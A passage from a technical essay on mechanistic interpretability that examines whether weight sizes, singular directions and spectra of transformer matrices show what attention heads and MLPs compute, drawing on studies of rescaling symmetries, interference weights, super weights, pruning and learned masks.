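$S$ can stretch, rotate or mix the coordinates inside the head. Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, calculates that this freedom makes a fraction $1/(2H)$ of the weights redundant in a standard attention block with $H$ heads, or one in 24 for GPT-2 small. The redundancy is not confined to particular weights, so nobody can remove it by simply deleting some of them. The separate norms of the four matrices depend on an arbitrary choice of $S$, while the products $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ do not.

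Rotary position encoding, which many current models use, removes most of this freedom for the query and key matrices. It groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle equal to the token's position times that pair's rate. $S$ must commute with all of these rotations, and *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) shows that this leaves only a rotation and a positive rescaling within each pair. In a head with 128 dimensions, that means 128 free numbers instead of 16,384. Mixing coordinates from different pairs or stretching one coordinate of a pair more than the other would change the output. *FPTQuant* (2025) notes that reflections are also ruled out, because they don't commute with rotations. Multiplying the whole query matrix by 10 and dividing the key matrix by 10 still leaves the output unchanged.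 The value and output matrices keep all their freedom, since the encoding doesn't rotate values.

In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key head, so a change to the keys must be offset in every query head in the group to keep the attention scores the same. Qwen3 and some other models normalize each query and key, so multiplying the query matrix by 10 has no effect even if the key matrix is unchanged.

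Some models add a fixed vector, the key bias, to every key. This bias has no effect, whatever its norm, because it shifts all of a query's attention scores by the same amount, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. The exception is models with rotary encoding, where the bias can have an effect because the encoding rotates it by a different angle at each position.

MLPs allow fewer changes, because a general rotation can't pass through a function that acts on each entry separately. But SwiGLU, the usual MLP design in recent models, computes the hidden vector by multiplying a gate, entry by entry, with a second linear map of the input. Kim (2026) points out in *Same Function, Different Gradients* that one can multiply any row of this second map by a nonzero number and divide the matching column of the output matrix by the same number without changing the MLP's output.

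The learned factors in the normalization step, called gains, can also make the size of a weight misleading. If $g$ is the vector of gains and $W$ the next matrix, only the product $W\,\mathrm{diag}(g)$ affects the output, so a column of large weights behind a gain of 0.001 acts like a column of small ones. Analysts should multiply the gains into every matrix applied to the normalized stream before comparing norms.

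Trained models are usually fairly well balanced. Kim found that equalizing the paired norms in eight public checkpoints took factors between 0.837 and 1.077. Weight decay encourages this balance. If it penalizes $c^2\lVert W_Q\rVert^2 + \lVert W_K\rVert^2/c^2$, where $c$ doesn't affect the output, the penalty is smallest when the two terms are equal. However, some compression methods deliberately move scale from one matrix to another, so a model downloaded after such a step may be far from balanced.

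Kim also tested how rescaling affects rankings by raw gradient norm, which some pruning methods use. Kim rescaled heads in small text classifiers without changing their predictions. Under this kind of rescaling, when a weight grows tenfold, its gradient shrinks tenfold. In the median of 66 tests, one of a layer's three top-ranked heads was the same before and after rescaling. For one ELECTRA model, Kim pruned the 22 heads with the lowest gradient norms. Accuracy was 50.92% with the ranking from the original weights and 94.84% with the ranking from the rescaled ones, although the two sets of pruned heads differed in only four heads. Rescaling did not change the rankings by ablation in any of the 66 tests. Multiplying each weight by its gradient, as Taylor importance does, also cancels the scale. Equalizing the norms first made the gradient rankings agree, but the heads they ranked lowest could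 still be ones the model needed.

### Depth and weight decay

Even the OV product has no meaningful size on its own. Each block normalizes the stream before reading it, so multiplying the embeddings and everything that later writes to the stream by 10 would make every $W_{OV}$ ten times larger without changing the predictions. The length of a head's output matters only relative to the length of the stream it is added to.

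In GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, the length of the stream grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, or nearly fivefold in total. A head in layer 41 therefore has to write a vector about five times as long as one in layer 5 to change the stream's direction as much. The norms of the OV matrices grow at about the same rate as the attention outputs, so a ranking by norm favours late heads even if early ones have the same relative influence. MLP outputs also grow at this rate, but the norms of the MLP weight matrices do not. A larger share of neurons is active in later layers, which partly explains the difference. Other models differ, and in some the stream gets shorter in places, so it is best to measure its length in the model under study. The first position needs separate treatment because the stream there is often far longer than at other positions.

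Weight decay gives some reason to expect unused weights to be small. AdamW, a common optimizer, shrinks every weight slightly at each step, whatever its gradient. With learning rate $\eta$ and decay coefficient $\lambda$, a weight whose gradient is always zero follows

$$w_T = w_0(1-\eta\lambda)^T \approx w_0\, e^{-\eta\lambda T}.$$

How far an unused weight shrinks depends on the training run. *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions* (Ding, 2026) lists $\eta\lambda T$, the product of peak learning rate, decay coefficient and number of training steps, for Pythia, a family of open models. It is 1.43 for the 70-million-parameter model and 0.17 for the 6.9-billion-parameter one. A completely unused weight would therefore keep at least 24% of its starting value in the small model and 84% in the large one, and probably more, because the learning rate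 fell during training. Training for 500,000 steps at a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay coefficient of 0.1 would shrink such a weight to about three ten-millionths of its starting value.

A weight that barely matters can also stay large because of noise. Adam divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so tiny random gradients still produce steps of ordinary size. If the steps were independent and of typical size $\eta$, the weight would settle at a typical size of $\sqrt{\eta/2\lambda}$. With the settings above, that is 0.039, which is a normal size for a weight in a trained model.

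Ding compared 11 Qwen models and found groups of unusually small weights in the early MLPs of all seven with 3 billion parameters or more, but in none of the four with 1.5 billion. In one block that Ding examined closely, much of the group consisted of hidden channels whose weights were small together. These channels are good candidates for removal, but the method runs no text through the model, so it can't show that they are unused.

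### Large weights that do harm

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026) directly tested whether large weights are useful. The model was a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, four heads, a 256-dimensional residual stream, and no normalization or biases.

Without normalization, an input token's direct effect on the score of a possible next token is a fixed number. It is the product of the input token's embedding and the next token's row of the unembedding matrix. The model stores these two vectors but not their product, so Turner and colleagues call the product a *virtual weight*. They calculated virtual weights for the whole model. Because individual MLP neurons often respond to several unrelated things, they also trained a transcoder, a second network that predicts the MLP's output using 4,096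 features intended to be easier to interpret. The inputs were 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions, 5,120 in all.

| Virtual weights | What each one measures | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens → logits | Direct effect of an input on a next-token score | 5,120 × 4,096 |
| Tokens → features | Direct effect of an input on an MLP feature | 5,120 × 4,096 |
| Features → logits | Effect of an MLP feature on a next-token score | 4,096 × 4,096 |
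| Tokens → OV → logits | Effect of an attended input on a score, through one head | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 |
| Tokens → OV → features | Effect of an attended input on a feature, through one head | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 |
| QK | Effect of a pair of inputs on one head's attention score | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 |

There are about 331 million virtual weights, over a hundred times the number of stored parameters, so training can't set each one separately. A 256-dimensional stream can have at most 256 mutually perpendicular directions, but the vocabulary has 4,096 tokens. Strengthening the connection from one token to another therefore also changes connections to tokens with similar vectors. Turner and colleagues call a virtual weight an *interference weight* if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions.

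To find these weights, they measured effectiveness, an estimate of the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the weight:

$$\mathrm{fisher}(w) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[a^{\top}Fa\big] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big], \qquad F = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}.$$

Here $p$ is the vector of output probabilities and $a$ lists how much the weight adds to each logit. $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, and the formula is the second-order approximation to the KL divergence. For a weight that affects only the logit of token $j$, it reduces to

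$$\mathrm{fisher}(w) = \tfrac12\, w^2\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[s^2\, p_j(1-p_j)\big],$$

where $s$ is the strength of the source, such as a feature's activation. The probability matters as much as the weight. Suppose $s$ is always 1. A weight of 3 towards a token with a probability of one in a million has an effectiveness of 0.0000045 nats, while a weight of 0.5 towards a token with a probability of 0.3 scores 0.026. The second weight is a sixth of the size and nearly 6,000 times as effective.

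Effectiveness doesn't show whether a weight improves the predictions, so the study also measured helpfulness by ablation. For a weight that affects only one logit, there is an exact formula:

$$\mathrm{helpfulness}(w) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log\big(1 - p_j(1-e^{-sw})\big) + sw\,\mathbf{1}_{j=t}\Big].$$

The first term is the change in the logarithm of the softmax's denominator. The second term applies only when $j$ is the correct next token $t$, because removing the weight then also lowers that token's score.

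The clearest interference weight starts at the token "IN". In the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the correct token after "IN" is "E", but the largest direct weight from "IN" points to "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so the second term of the formula is always zero. The first term is always negative because the weight is positive. Removing the weight would therefore lower the loss every time "IN" appears. The weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN", because other parts of the model keep the probability of "utions" low. Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, and the other tokens near the top are also plausible upper-case continuations.

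Large weights can also be helpful, as in a feature that responds to Chinese text. Its largest positive weights point to the Chinese full stop and to bytes that begin Chinese characters, and its strongest negative weights suppress pieces of words in the Latin alphabet. Sorting these weights by effectiveness hardly changes the list. In a feature for the ends of words in French and other European languages, however, the largest weights are harmful and point to Arabic-script tokens. Sorting by effectiveness moves these down the list but leaves other harmful weights mixed in with the helpful ones.

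In another feature, two large contributions cancel. The feature is strongly active only on newlines, mostly in computer code, but its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text. Position also affects the feature through attention, in almost exactly the opposite way (a slope of −0.993), so the two effects add up to little more than a constant. An analyst who looked only at the direct weights would wrongly conclude that the feature tracks position.

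To see whether these cases were typical, Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights from all six groups. The least effective weights barely helped or harmed, those in the middle included both helpful and harmful ones, and the most effective were all helpful. In every group, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as the most effective harmful one. Weight size did not separate helpful weights from harmful ones as consistently.

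They then removed virtual weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. The original loss was 3.38 nats. Removing 45% of the weights raised it by 0.00015 nats, removing 70% by 0.011, and removing 85% by 0.07. Removing the same share in order of size raised the loss more at every level. Among the separate groups, the only exception was the negative weights from features to logits.

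Removing virtual weights doesn't produce a smaller model. Each one is a product of stored matrices, so you can't delete it by editing the original parameters. The 30% left after removing the least effective 70% is about 99 million numbers, 34 times the size of the original transformer. Cutting the virtual weights to 1%, roughly the original size, badly damaged the predictions. A better score for ranking the weights wouldn't help much, because 47.6% of a random sample of 7,765 were helpful on average. The best 2.43% accounted for 90% of the sample's total helpfulness, but even that share of the full set would be 8 million weights.

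The result depends on the features chosen to describe the model. Turner and colleagues think that better features might need far fewer weights, and some of their transcoder's features still had several meanings. They also trained the transformer without weight decay and stopped while its loss was still falling, so the share of large but useless weights could differ in an ordinary model. The case of "IN" and "utions" is more secure because it involves no transcoder. Showing the same thing in a large model would be much harder, since measuring effectiveness here took 537 million tokens, and measuring the helpfulness of just the sampled weights took a billion.

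### Single weights that break a model

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that removing one weight, which they called a *super weight*, can raise perplexity about a thousandfold and reduce accuracy to the level of guessing. According to Apple, where some of the researchers worked, the original Llama 7B has a single super weight, at row 3968 and column 7003 of the MLP output matrix in layer 2 (counting from 0). Removing thousands of other outlier weights, including larger ones, did little damage.

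A super weight matters because it multiplies an extremely large activation in one hidden channel of an early MLP. The huge product is added to one coordinate of the residual stream and persists through later layers. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) explains that normalization turns every token with such a spike into nearly the same vector, which gives some heads a fixed attention sink. Apple also reports that removing a super weight makes common words such as "the" much more probable and words with more content less probable.

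Yu and colleagues find super weights by running one prompt and looking for an MLP output matrix whose input and output activations both spike. The candidate is the weight that connects the two spikes. The search doesn't require this weight to be the largest in its matrix.

This matters for judging *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, July 2026), which disputes how general the finding is. The paper confirms the collapse in all five models where the researchers zeroed weights at the published locations. For example, perplexity rose from 13.09 to 47,951 in OLMo 1B and became infinite in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. In five other models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the researchers instead zeroed the two largest weights in the MLP output matrices and found almost no change. They concluded that super weights are not universal.

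The second test looked for super weights by size, so it doesn't support that conclusion. Yu and colleagues had already found that weights larger than the super weight could be removed without harm. The test does show that size is a poor way to find super weights. The largest weights in Qwen2.5 1.5B were about 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo 1B, but removing them did nothing. Running the activation search on the same five models would be a fair test.

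*Language models are getting harder to kill* (Wesel, 2025), a company blog post that did use activations, gives better evidence that some models lack super weights. It tested mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many small MLPs, called experts. All the models had activation spikes and candidate super weights, but only Qwen3-MoE stopped producing coherent text when Wesel zeroed the candidates. Qwen3-MoE's three super weights were in the same experts that *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* had identified as critical. Some spikes in other models appeared with one demonstration prompt but disappeared in an average over 100 varied prompts, so a search with a single prompt can produce false candidates, and it could also miss real ones. Wesel also suggests that some spikes may originate outside the MLP output matrix.

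Outlier weights are much more common than confirmed super weights. Ding found outliers in all eight checkpoints examined for them. In a typical block, the largest weight was 7 to 28 times the 99th percentile, depending on the model. In Pythia 70M, one weight had become an outlier by step 5,000 and kept growing, but we can't tell from its size whether removing it would harm the model.

The July paper also tested whether training only the important weights is an efficient way to adapt a model. Training between 100 and 8,192 of the largest weights lowered OLMo 1B's score on a four-choice test to about 25%, which is chance. Training 4,096 random weights in the MLP output matrices raised its score from 60.65% to 64.18% in a single run. But the published list for this model contains only two super weights, so nearly all the weights trained in the failed runs were large but not super weights.

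### Pruning by size and by activation

Magnitude pruning, one of the oldest ways to shrink a neural network, deletes the weights with the smallest absolute values. In large language models it works badly. A 2023 method called Wanda, from *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023), made a small change that helped a great deal. It scores the weight in row $i$ and column $j$ as

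$$\text{score}_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j\rVert_2,$$

where $X_j$ contains the values of input $j$ over some calibration data, the text on which one measures importance. It then deletes the lowest scores in each row. A weight of 0.5 whose input has a norm of 0.1 scores 0.05, while a weight of 0.1 whose input has a norm of 10 scores 1. Magnitude pruning would delete the second weight first, and Wanda the first.

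Removing $W_{ij}$ changes output $i$ by $W_{ij}x_j$ at each token, so the score is the square root of the total squared change in the matrix's output. The score also removes some of the ambiguity in weight size. Folding a normalization gain into the matrix multiplies the weight by the gain and divides its input by the same amount, so the score stays the same. Multiplying a whole row by 10 doesn't change the ranking of weights within that row. But a change of basis that mixes a head's coordinates can still change the ranking.

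*Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) compared the methods on several models. Magnitude pruning consistently gave the highest perplexity, and it damaged the models so badly that the paper left it out of later experiments. Wanda kept perplexity close to the original on most models, as did SparseGPT, which also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the deleted ones. But on Falcon 7B, Wanda raised perplexity from 19.93 to 85.68.

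Among later methods that build on Wanda, OWL prunes less in layers with many activation outliers, and Wanda++ adds gradients to the score. Wanda measures only the change in one matrix's output, which might not affect later layers. Fisher effectiveness measures the change in the predictions. For a weight that affects one logit, it multiplies $w^2$ by the average of $s^2p_j(1-p_j)$, while the square of Wanda's score multiplies $w^2$ by the sum of the squared inputs. Magnitude pruning uses no data and treats the factor multiplying $w^2$ as the same for every weight.

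### What a small weight can show

Size is conclusive when a product is exactly zero. If $W_{OV} = 0$ and the model has no value biases, the head writes nothing on any text. With a value bias $b_V$, it still writes the constant vector $W_O b_V$, because its attention weights sum to one. Checking the sizes of $W_O$ and $W_V$ separately isn't enough, because both can be large and still have a product of zero if $W_O$ maps every output of $W_V$ to zero.

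A product close to zero gives an upper limit on the head's output. If $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value of $W_{OV}$, the model uses RMSNorm, and the gains are already part of the matrix, then every normalized vector has a length of at most $\sqrt d$. The head's output is a weighted average of such vectors after multiplication by $W_{OV}$, so without biases

$$\lVert \text{head output}\rVert \le \sigma_1\sqrt d.$$

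For $\sigma_1 = 0.001$ and $d = 4096$, the limit is 0.064. If the stream has a length of 100 at that point, the head can add at most 0.064% of that length. Calibration data cannot give this guarantee, because another text might activate the head more strongly. However, a later matrix could amplify the direction the head writes to, and many small outputs can add up, so an ablation is still needed to show that the head has little effect.

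A head whose QK product is zero, by contrast, can still be useful. Without biases, its attention scores are all equal, so it gives the same weight to every token it can attend to and writes the average of what its OV matrix produces from them. That average could help detect the language of a text, for example. Similarly, an MLP neuron whose output weights are all zero contributes nothing, but one whose input weights are all zero can still write a constant vector that the model depends on if the MLP has biases.

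## Whether principal components of weight matrices show the computation

A norm sums up a whole matrix in one number, but a head may use only a few of the directions its matrices contain. Many researchers therefore look at singular directions, which they often call the principal components of the weights, although they don't subtract the mean first, as principal component analysis does. They hope the few directions with the largest singular values show what a head or MLP computes, and engineers hope to delete the rest.

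### What the decomposition gives

Let $z$ be the attention-weighted average of the normalized vectors that a head attends to. The head then writes

$$W_{OV}\, z = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i \cdot z)\, u_i.$$

Both $v_i$ and $u_i$ lie in the residual stream, so an analyst can compare them with embeddings or with the directions that other heads read.

In the QK matrix, the head reads along both vectors and writes along neither. The attention score from position $i$ to position $j$ is

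$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\sum_k \sigma_k\,(u_k\cdot n_i)(v_k\cdot n_j).$$

Term $k$ raises the attention score when the attending token contains $u_k$ and the attended token contains $v_k$. Adding the same amount to every attended token's score doesn't change the softmax output, so even a term with a huge $\sigma_k$ has no effect on the attention weights if all the attended tokens contain the same amount of $v_k$.

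The decomposition has to start from the product $W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top}W_K$, because its factors can have dominant directions that the product lacks. Suppose a head has two dimensions, with $W_Q = \mathrm{diag}(10,\, 0.1)$ and $W_K = \mathrm{diag}(0.1,\, 10)$. The SVD of $W_Q$ puts 99.99% of its squared norm in the first direction, and the SVD of $W_K$ puts the same share in the second. The product is the identity matrix, whose singular values are equal. In GPT-2 small, $W_{QK}$ is a 768 × 768 matrix with at most 64 nonzero singular values, which can be computed from a 64 × 64 matrix. If $W_Q^{\top} = Q_1R_1$ and $W_K^{\top} = Q_2R_2$, where $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ have perpendicular unit columns, then $W_{QK} = Q_1(R_1R_2^{\top})Q_2^{\top}$, and the 64 × 64 matrix $R_1R_2^{\top}$ has the same nonzero singular values as $W_{QK}$.

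With rotary encoding, the singular directions of the effective QK matrix change with the distance between the two tokens, so a decomposition at distance zero could miss a head that mainly attends 50 tokens back.

An MLP's two weight matrices can't be multiplied into one, because a nonlinear function separates them. An analyst can decompose each matrix separately, but after the nonlinearity, the contributions from the input matrix's singular directions don't generally sum to the neuron's output. For example, if two directions contribute 3 and −2 to a neuron that sets negative values to zero, the neuron outputs 1. Applying the function to each contribution separately would give 3 and 0, which sum to 3.

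### Large singular values with little output

Keeping only the top singular direction of a weight matrix can discard nearly all of the output variance, even when that direction holds nearly all of the matrix's squared norm. For example, the first direction of $W = \mathrm{diag}(10, 1)$ holds $100/101$, or 99%, of the squared norm. If the inputs have mean zero and vary independently, with a standard deviation of 0.01 along the first direction and 1 along the second, then the outputs have standard deviations of 0.1 and 1. The first direction therefore produces only $0.01/1.01$, or about 1%, of the output variance.

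The general formula needs the second-moment matrix of the inputs, $C = \mathbb{E}[xx^{\top}]$. Because the output directions are perpendicular, the average squared output splits exactly into

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert Wx\rVert^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2\; v_i^{\top} C\, v_i.$$

Each term measures how much zero-ablating that direction would remove from the matrix's output. Replacing $C$ with the covariance gives the same measure for mean ablation. These terms score directions in the way that Wanda scores single weights.

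One can also change the directions themselves by decomposing $WC^{1/2}$ instead of $W$. In the example this matrix is $\mathrm{diag}(0.1, 1)$, so the direction that contributes most to the output comes first. Cutting $WC^{1/2}$ to rank $k$ and multiplying by $C^{-1/2}$ gives the rank-$k$ replacement for $W$ with the smallest average squared error in the output. *ZeroSumSVD technical review* (2026) calls it simply wrong to drop small singular values of $W$ in a language model, because the model only uses $W$ multiplied by its inputs. Storing $k$ directions of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix as two thin factors takes $8{,}192k$ numbers, so low rank saves space only if more than half of the directions are dropped.

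For an OV matrix, $C$ should describe the averages $z$, not the individual tokens. A head that nearly always attends to a sink receives almost the same $z$ whatever the text contains.

### Whether later layers read the output

Weighting by the inputs still doesn't account for what happens to the output. Suppose the next layer in the example multiplies the first output by 20 and the second by 0.1. The standard deviations become 2 and 0.1, so the first direction's share of the variance, which had fallen from 99% to 1%, rises to 99.8% without any change to $W$.

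The Fisher matrix $F$ from the study of virtual weights extends the formula to the predictions. If $J$ is the derivative of the logits with respect to the output of $W$ at the same position, the KL divergence from removing direction $i$ there is approximately

$$\tfrac12\,\sigma_i^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[(v_i\cdot x)^2\; u_i^{\top}J^{\top}FJ\,u_i\big].$$

This is still a local estimate, and it has the same weakness as other gradient methods when a softmax is saturated. It also leaves out effects that reach the output through other positions.

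Some researchers use only the weights to look for later heads that read an earlier head's output. Elhage and colleagues' composition score is the norm of the product of the two heads' matrices, divided by the product of their separate norms. Overlaps between directions with large singular values therefore count more. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) ignore singular values in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*. They add up the squared cosines of the angles between the subspace one head writes to and the subspace another reads from. In GPT-2 small, this sum can range from 0 to 64, and would average $64^2/768$, or 5.3, for two random subspaces.

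The subspace measure and the composition score mostly agree over all pairs of heads, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% by either score, the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19. Part of this drop comes from the selection, because choosing pairs that are extreme on at least one measure lowers any correlation. But the strongest links also involve different heads. Many of the strongest links by the subspace measure join heads with known roles in the IOI task, while the heads in the top composition scores include 16 with known roles and 30 without. Including singular values seems to add more noise than information here. Neither score uses any text, so a strong link only means that the later head could read what the earlier one writes.

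### Directions that people can read

Interest in singular directions grew after a 2022 blog post by Beren Millidge and Sid Black. They multiplied the output directions of GPT-2's OV and MLP matrices by the unembedding matrix and listed the tokens with the highest scores. Many lists had an obvious theme. Deleting single directions changed the scores of related tokens, but changing the model's final output was surprisingly hard, apparently because several layers did similar work.

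The largest directions were often the hardest to interpret. In a comment on the post, Brown described the same pattern in VGG-16, an image classifier, where the top direction tended to respond to fur or hair, which many classes share. That makes sense if the top direction reflects what is most common in the data.

A readable list of tokens is weak evidence about computation. Latent semantic analysis, an old technique for searching documents, also finds readable topics by applying SVD to a table of how often each word occurs in each document, even though the table doesn't compute anything. The topics appear because words that occur together have similar vectors, and SVD groups similar vectors in any matrix.

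Editing a model according to the labels is a better test. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Weights to Concepts* with CLIP, a model that represents images and text in one shared space. They decomposed the OV matrix of every head in the last four layers of its image encoder into a total of 4,096 directions, and described each output direction as a combination of a few phrases from a large dictionary. They described one direction as "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter".

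CLIP often identifies a bird partly by its background, so it makes mistakes on Waterbirds, a set of pictures that put birds in the wrong habitat. To correct this, the researchers then used a language model to pick out the directions whose labels concerned backgrounds, and set those directions' singular values to zero.

| Edit | Overall accuracy (%) | Accuracy on the worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
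| None | 73.5 | 47.9 |
| Same number of random directions removed | 72.0 | 45.1 |
| Whole heads removed | 81.8 | 68.0 |
| Directions labelled as background removed | 82.7 | 70.6 |

This is good evidence that the labels were meaningful, because nobody had run any images through the model to choose the directions, and random removal made things slightly worse. However, removing whole heads gave most of the gain. The same method was much less effective at stopping CLIP from retrieving unsafe images. With unsafe text as the query, CLIP put the matching safe image in the top ten 29.3% of the time before the edit and 29.5% after.

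CLIP's last layers are also easy to interpret. Their outputs go almost directly into the final image vector, which CLIP compares with text, so there is little later processing that could transform them or leave them unused. In the early layers of a language model, a direction's similarity to certain tokens is much weaker evidence of its role.

*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (ICML 2026) makes a similar case for MLPs. It splits their weight matrices into perpendicular, interpretable rank-one pieces. This saves a lot of computing because it doesn't require training a second network, such as a transcoder. But the nonlinearity still combines the pieces, so they need to be tested inside the running model. Directions with large singular values can matter. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and Salzmann, 2025) found that the singular directions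 of layers predict when a few tokens' vectors will suddenly grow to enormous lengths, as they also do because of super weights.

### Learned masks over singular directions

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, chose directions by their effect on the output instead of by size. They decomposed the QK and OV matrices of every head in GPT-2 small and both matrices of every MLP. To include the biases, they added a constant 1 to each input and an extra row to each matrix. Every singular direction then got a mask $m$ between 0 and 1, and gradient descent adjusted all the masks to minimize

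$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_m) + \lambda\sum_i m_i.$$

The first part keeps the predictions close to the original's, and the second pushes masks towards zero. In the OV and MLP matrices, a mask of 0 replaces the direction's input with its value on a corrupted prompt, a form of counterfactual ablation. In the QK matrices, a mask of 0 deletes the direction.

The experiments covered three tasks: indirect object identification (IOI), completing a phrase such as "from the year 1314 to the year 13" with a later year, and completing "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with the right pronoun. The shapes of the matrices allow about 37,000 nonzero directions in total.

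| Task | Directions kept | KL divergence | Accuracy (masked / original) | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 8.7%, about 3,200 | 0.21 | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Later year | 4.8%, about 1,800 | 0.23 | not given | 0.33 |
| Pronoun | 3.2%, about 1,200 | 0.13 | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.86 |

The pronoun result is impressive. The exact match of 0.33 for years is low, but it is harder to judge because many different years would be correct completions. Ahmad and colleagues also report higher figures for the share of directions removed, such as 98.7% for IOI, but these include about 200,000 directions that are zero anyway because each head has a low rank.

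The masks show that a direction's singular value is a poor guide to whether the model uses it. In the pronoun task, the largest singular value among the directions the study lists is 22.07, for the top OV direction of head 7 in layer 11. This direction points towards "herself", "Her" and "hers", so anyone reading token lists would pick it out, but its mask is only 0.000013. Its average coefficient $v \cdot z$ is 0.755 on prompts about men and 0.774 on prompts about women, so its output differs by only $22.07 \times 0.019 = 0.42$ between them. The top direction of head 9 in layer 10 has a mask of 1, although its singular value is only 9.15. Its coefficient differs by 0.925 between the two kinds of prompt, so its output differs by 8.5.

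Deleting the direction could still change the model's predictions, despite its tiny mask. The direction writes a vector about 17 units long towards feminine pronouns on every prompt, whoever the prompt is about. Zero ablation would remove this constant, as it would for the head that always adds 3, and the model might then predict "he" too often.

A direction's activity can also be misleading. In the task about years, direction 26 of the QK matrix in head 9.1 (head 1 of layer 9) gives the relevant year the highest score in 90.9% of prompts, but its mask is 0.00003. Direction 37 does so in only 81.5% of prompts, but its mask is 1. Several directions in this head score the same token highly, and the penalty on masks favors dropping any direction that the others can replace.

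For prompts about men, Ahmad and colleagues also replaced the coefficients of the gendered directions with their averages for women, and added the resulting change to the final residual stream. The lead of "he" over "she" went from 2.53 logits to −1.10, and 83.5% of the predictions that had been "he" switched to "she". The reverse swap had a much weaker effect, reducing the lead of "she" over "he" from 2.84 to 1.01 and switching 4.7% of predictions. The paper's claim of perfect control comes from multiplying the change by up to 20. Almost any vector that points towards "she" would work at that strength, so the swap at normal strength is better evidence about what the model does.

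It isn't clear how much of this is due to SVD. An optimizer with 37,000 adjustable masks and a thousand or two training prompts per task, built from a few sentence patterns, might find a small sufficient set in almost any decomposition. The paper reports that learned masks did much better than keeping the largest singular directions or a random set of them, but its appendix gives no figures for either. Even with figures, that comparison would only show that learning which directions to keep works better than choosing them by size or at random.

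The missing experiment is to train the same masks on pieces that don't come from the SVD. For any rotation $R$ of a head's 64 internal coordinates, $W_{OV} = (W_OR^{\top})(RW_V)$, and multiplying each column of the first factor by the matching row of the second gives 64 rank-one pieces that also add up to $W_{OV}$. The SVD would have contributed little if masks on these pieces needed 3,000 directions to reach the same KL divergence, whereas needing 8,000 would show that the SVD's directions reflect real structure in the head.

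### Comparing a spectrum with a random matrix

Training starts from random weights, so one can ask which singular values are different from what chance would give. For a large $m \times n$ matrix with $m \le n$ and independent entries of standard deviation $s$, the Marchenko–Pastur law puts all the singular values between

$$s\sqrt n\,\big(1-\sqrt{m/n}\big) \quad\text{and}\quad s\sqrt n\,\big(1+\sqrt{m/n}\big).$$

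For a 1,024 × 4,096 matrix with $s = 0.02$, the limits are 0.64 and 1.92. Singular values above 1.92 suggest that training strengthened a direction, and values below 0.64 suggest that it weakened one, which is equally a sign of learning. In a square matrix the lower limit is zero, so no singular value can fall below it.

Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, compared the singular values of weight matrices in BERT, Pythia 410M and Llama 3.1 8B with this law. Query matrices had many singular values above the upper limit, while attention output matrices stayed close to random. Several MLP matrices had outliers at both ends. They then measured the largest cosine between each input direction $v_k$ and any principal component of the activations entering the matrix. In one BERT matrix, the directions at both ends of the spectrum scored above 0.5, and those inside the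 random range scored much lower. A random direction in 768 dimensions would score about 0.12.

In Pythia, the large directions began to align with principal components of the activations within the first 1,000 training steps, while the small ones did so only late in training. However, the alignment score uses the best match with any principal component, including those along which the activations barely vary, so a direction with a high score may still produce little output.

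In more direct experiments, the researchers sorted the singular values of each matrix into ten equal groups, set one group to zero in every matrix of a given type, and measured perplexity. Removing the largest tenth always increased perplexity greatly. In Pythia's MLP matrices, removing the smallest tenth increased it more than removing groups from the middle. The final version of *Small Singular Values Matter* reports that values outside the random range affect perplexity far more than those inside it.

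A small singular value can be important because it shrinks a large input. Suppose the activations have a standard deviation of 100 along one direction, and the matrix multiplies that direction by 0.05. The output has a standard deviation of 5, which is more than a direction with $\sigma = 2$ would produce from an input with a standard deviation of 1. The input-weighted formula would correctly rank the first direction above the second.

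The Marchenko–Pastur law describes a single matrix with independent entries, so it is not a suitable random baseline for a product such as $W_{QK}$, whose entries are not independent. *Gaussian Equivalence for Self-Attention* (Hayase, Collins and Karakida) makes the same point about the matrix of attention scores, where earlier work had assumed independence. For a head the size of GPT-2 small's, the largest squared singular value of a single random 64 × 768 matrix is about 1.66 times the average, while for the product of two such matrices it is about 2.04 times the average nonzero one. Using the single-matrix limit for the product would therefore make some random directions look learned.

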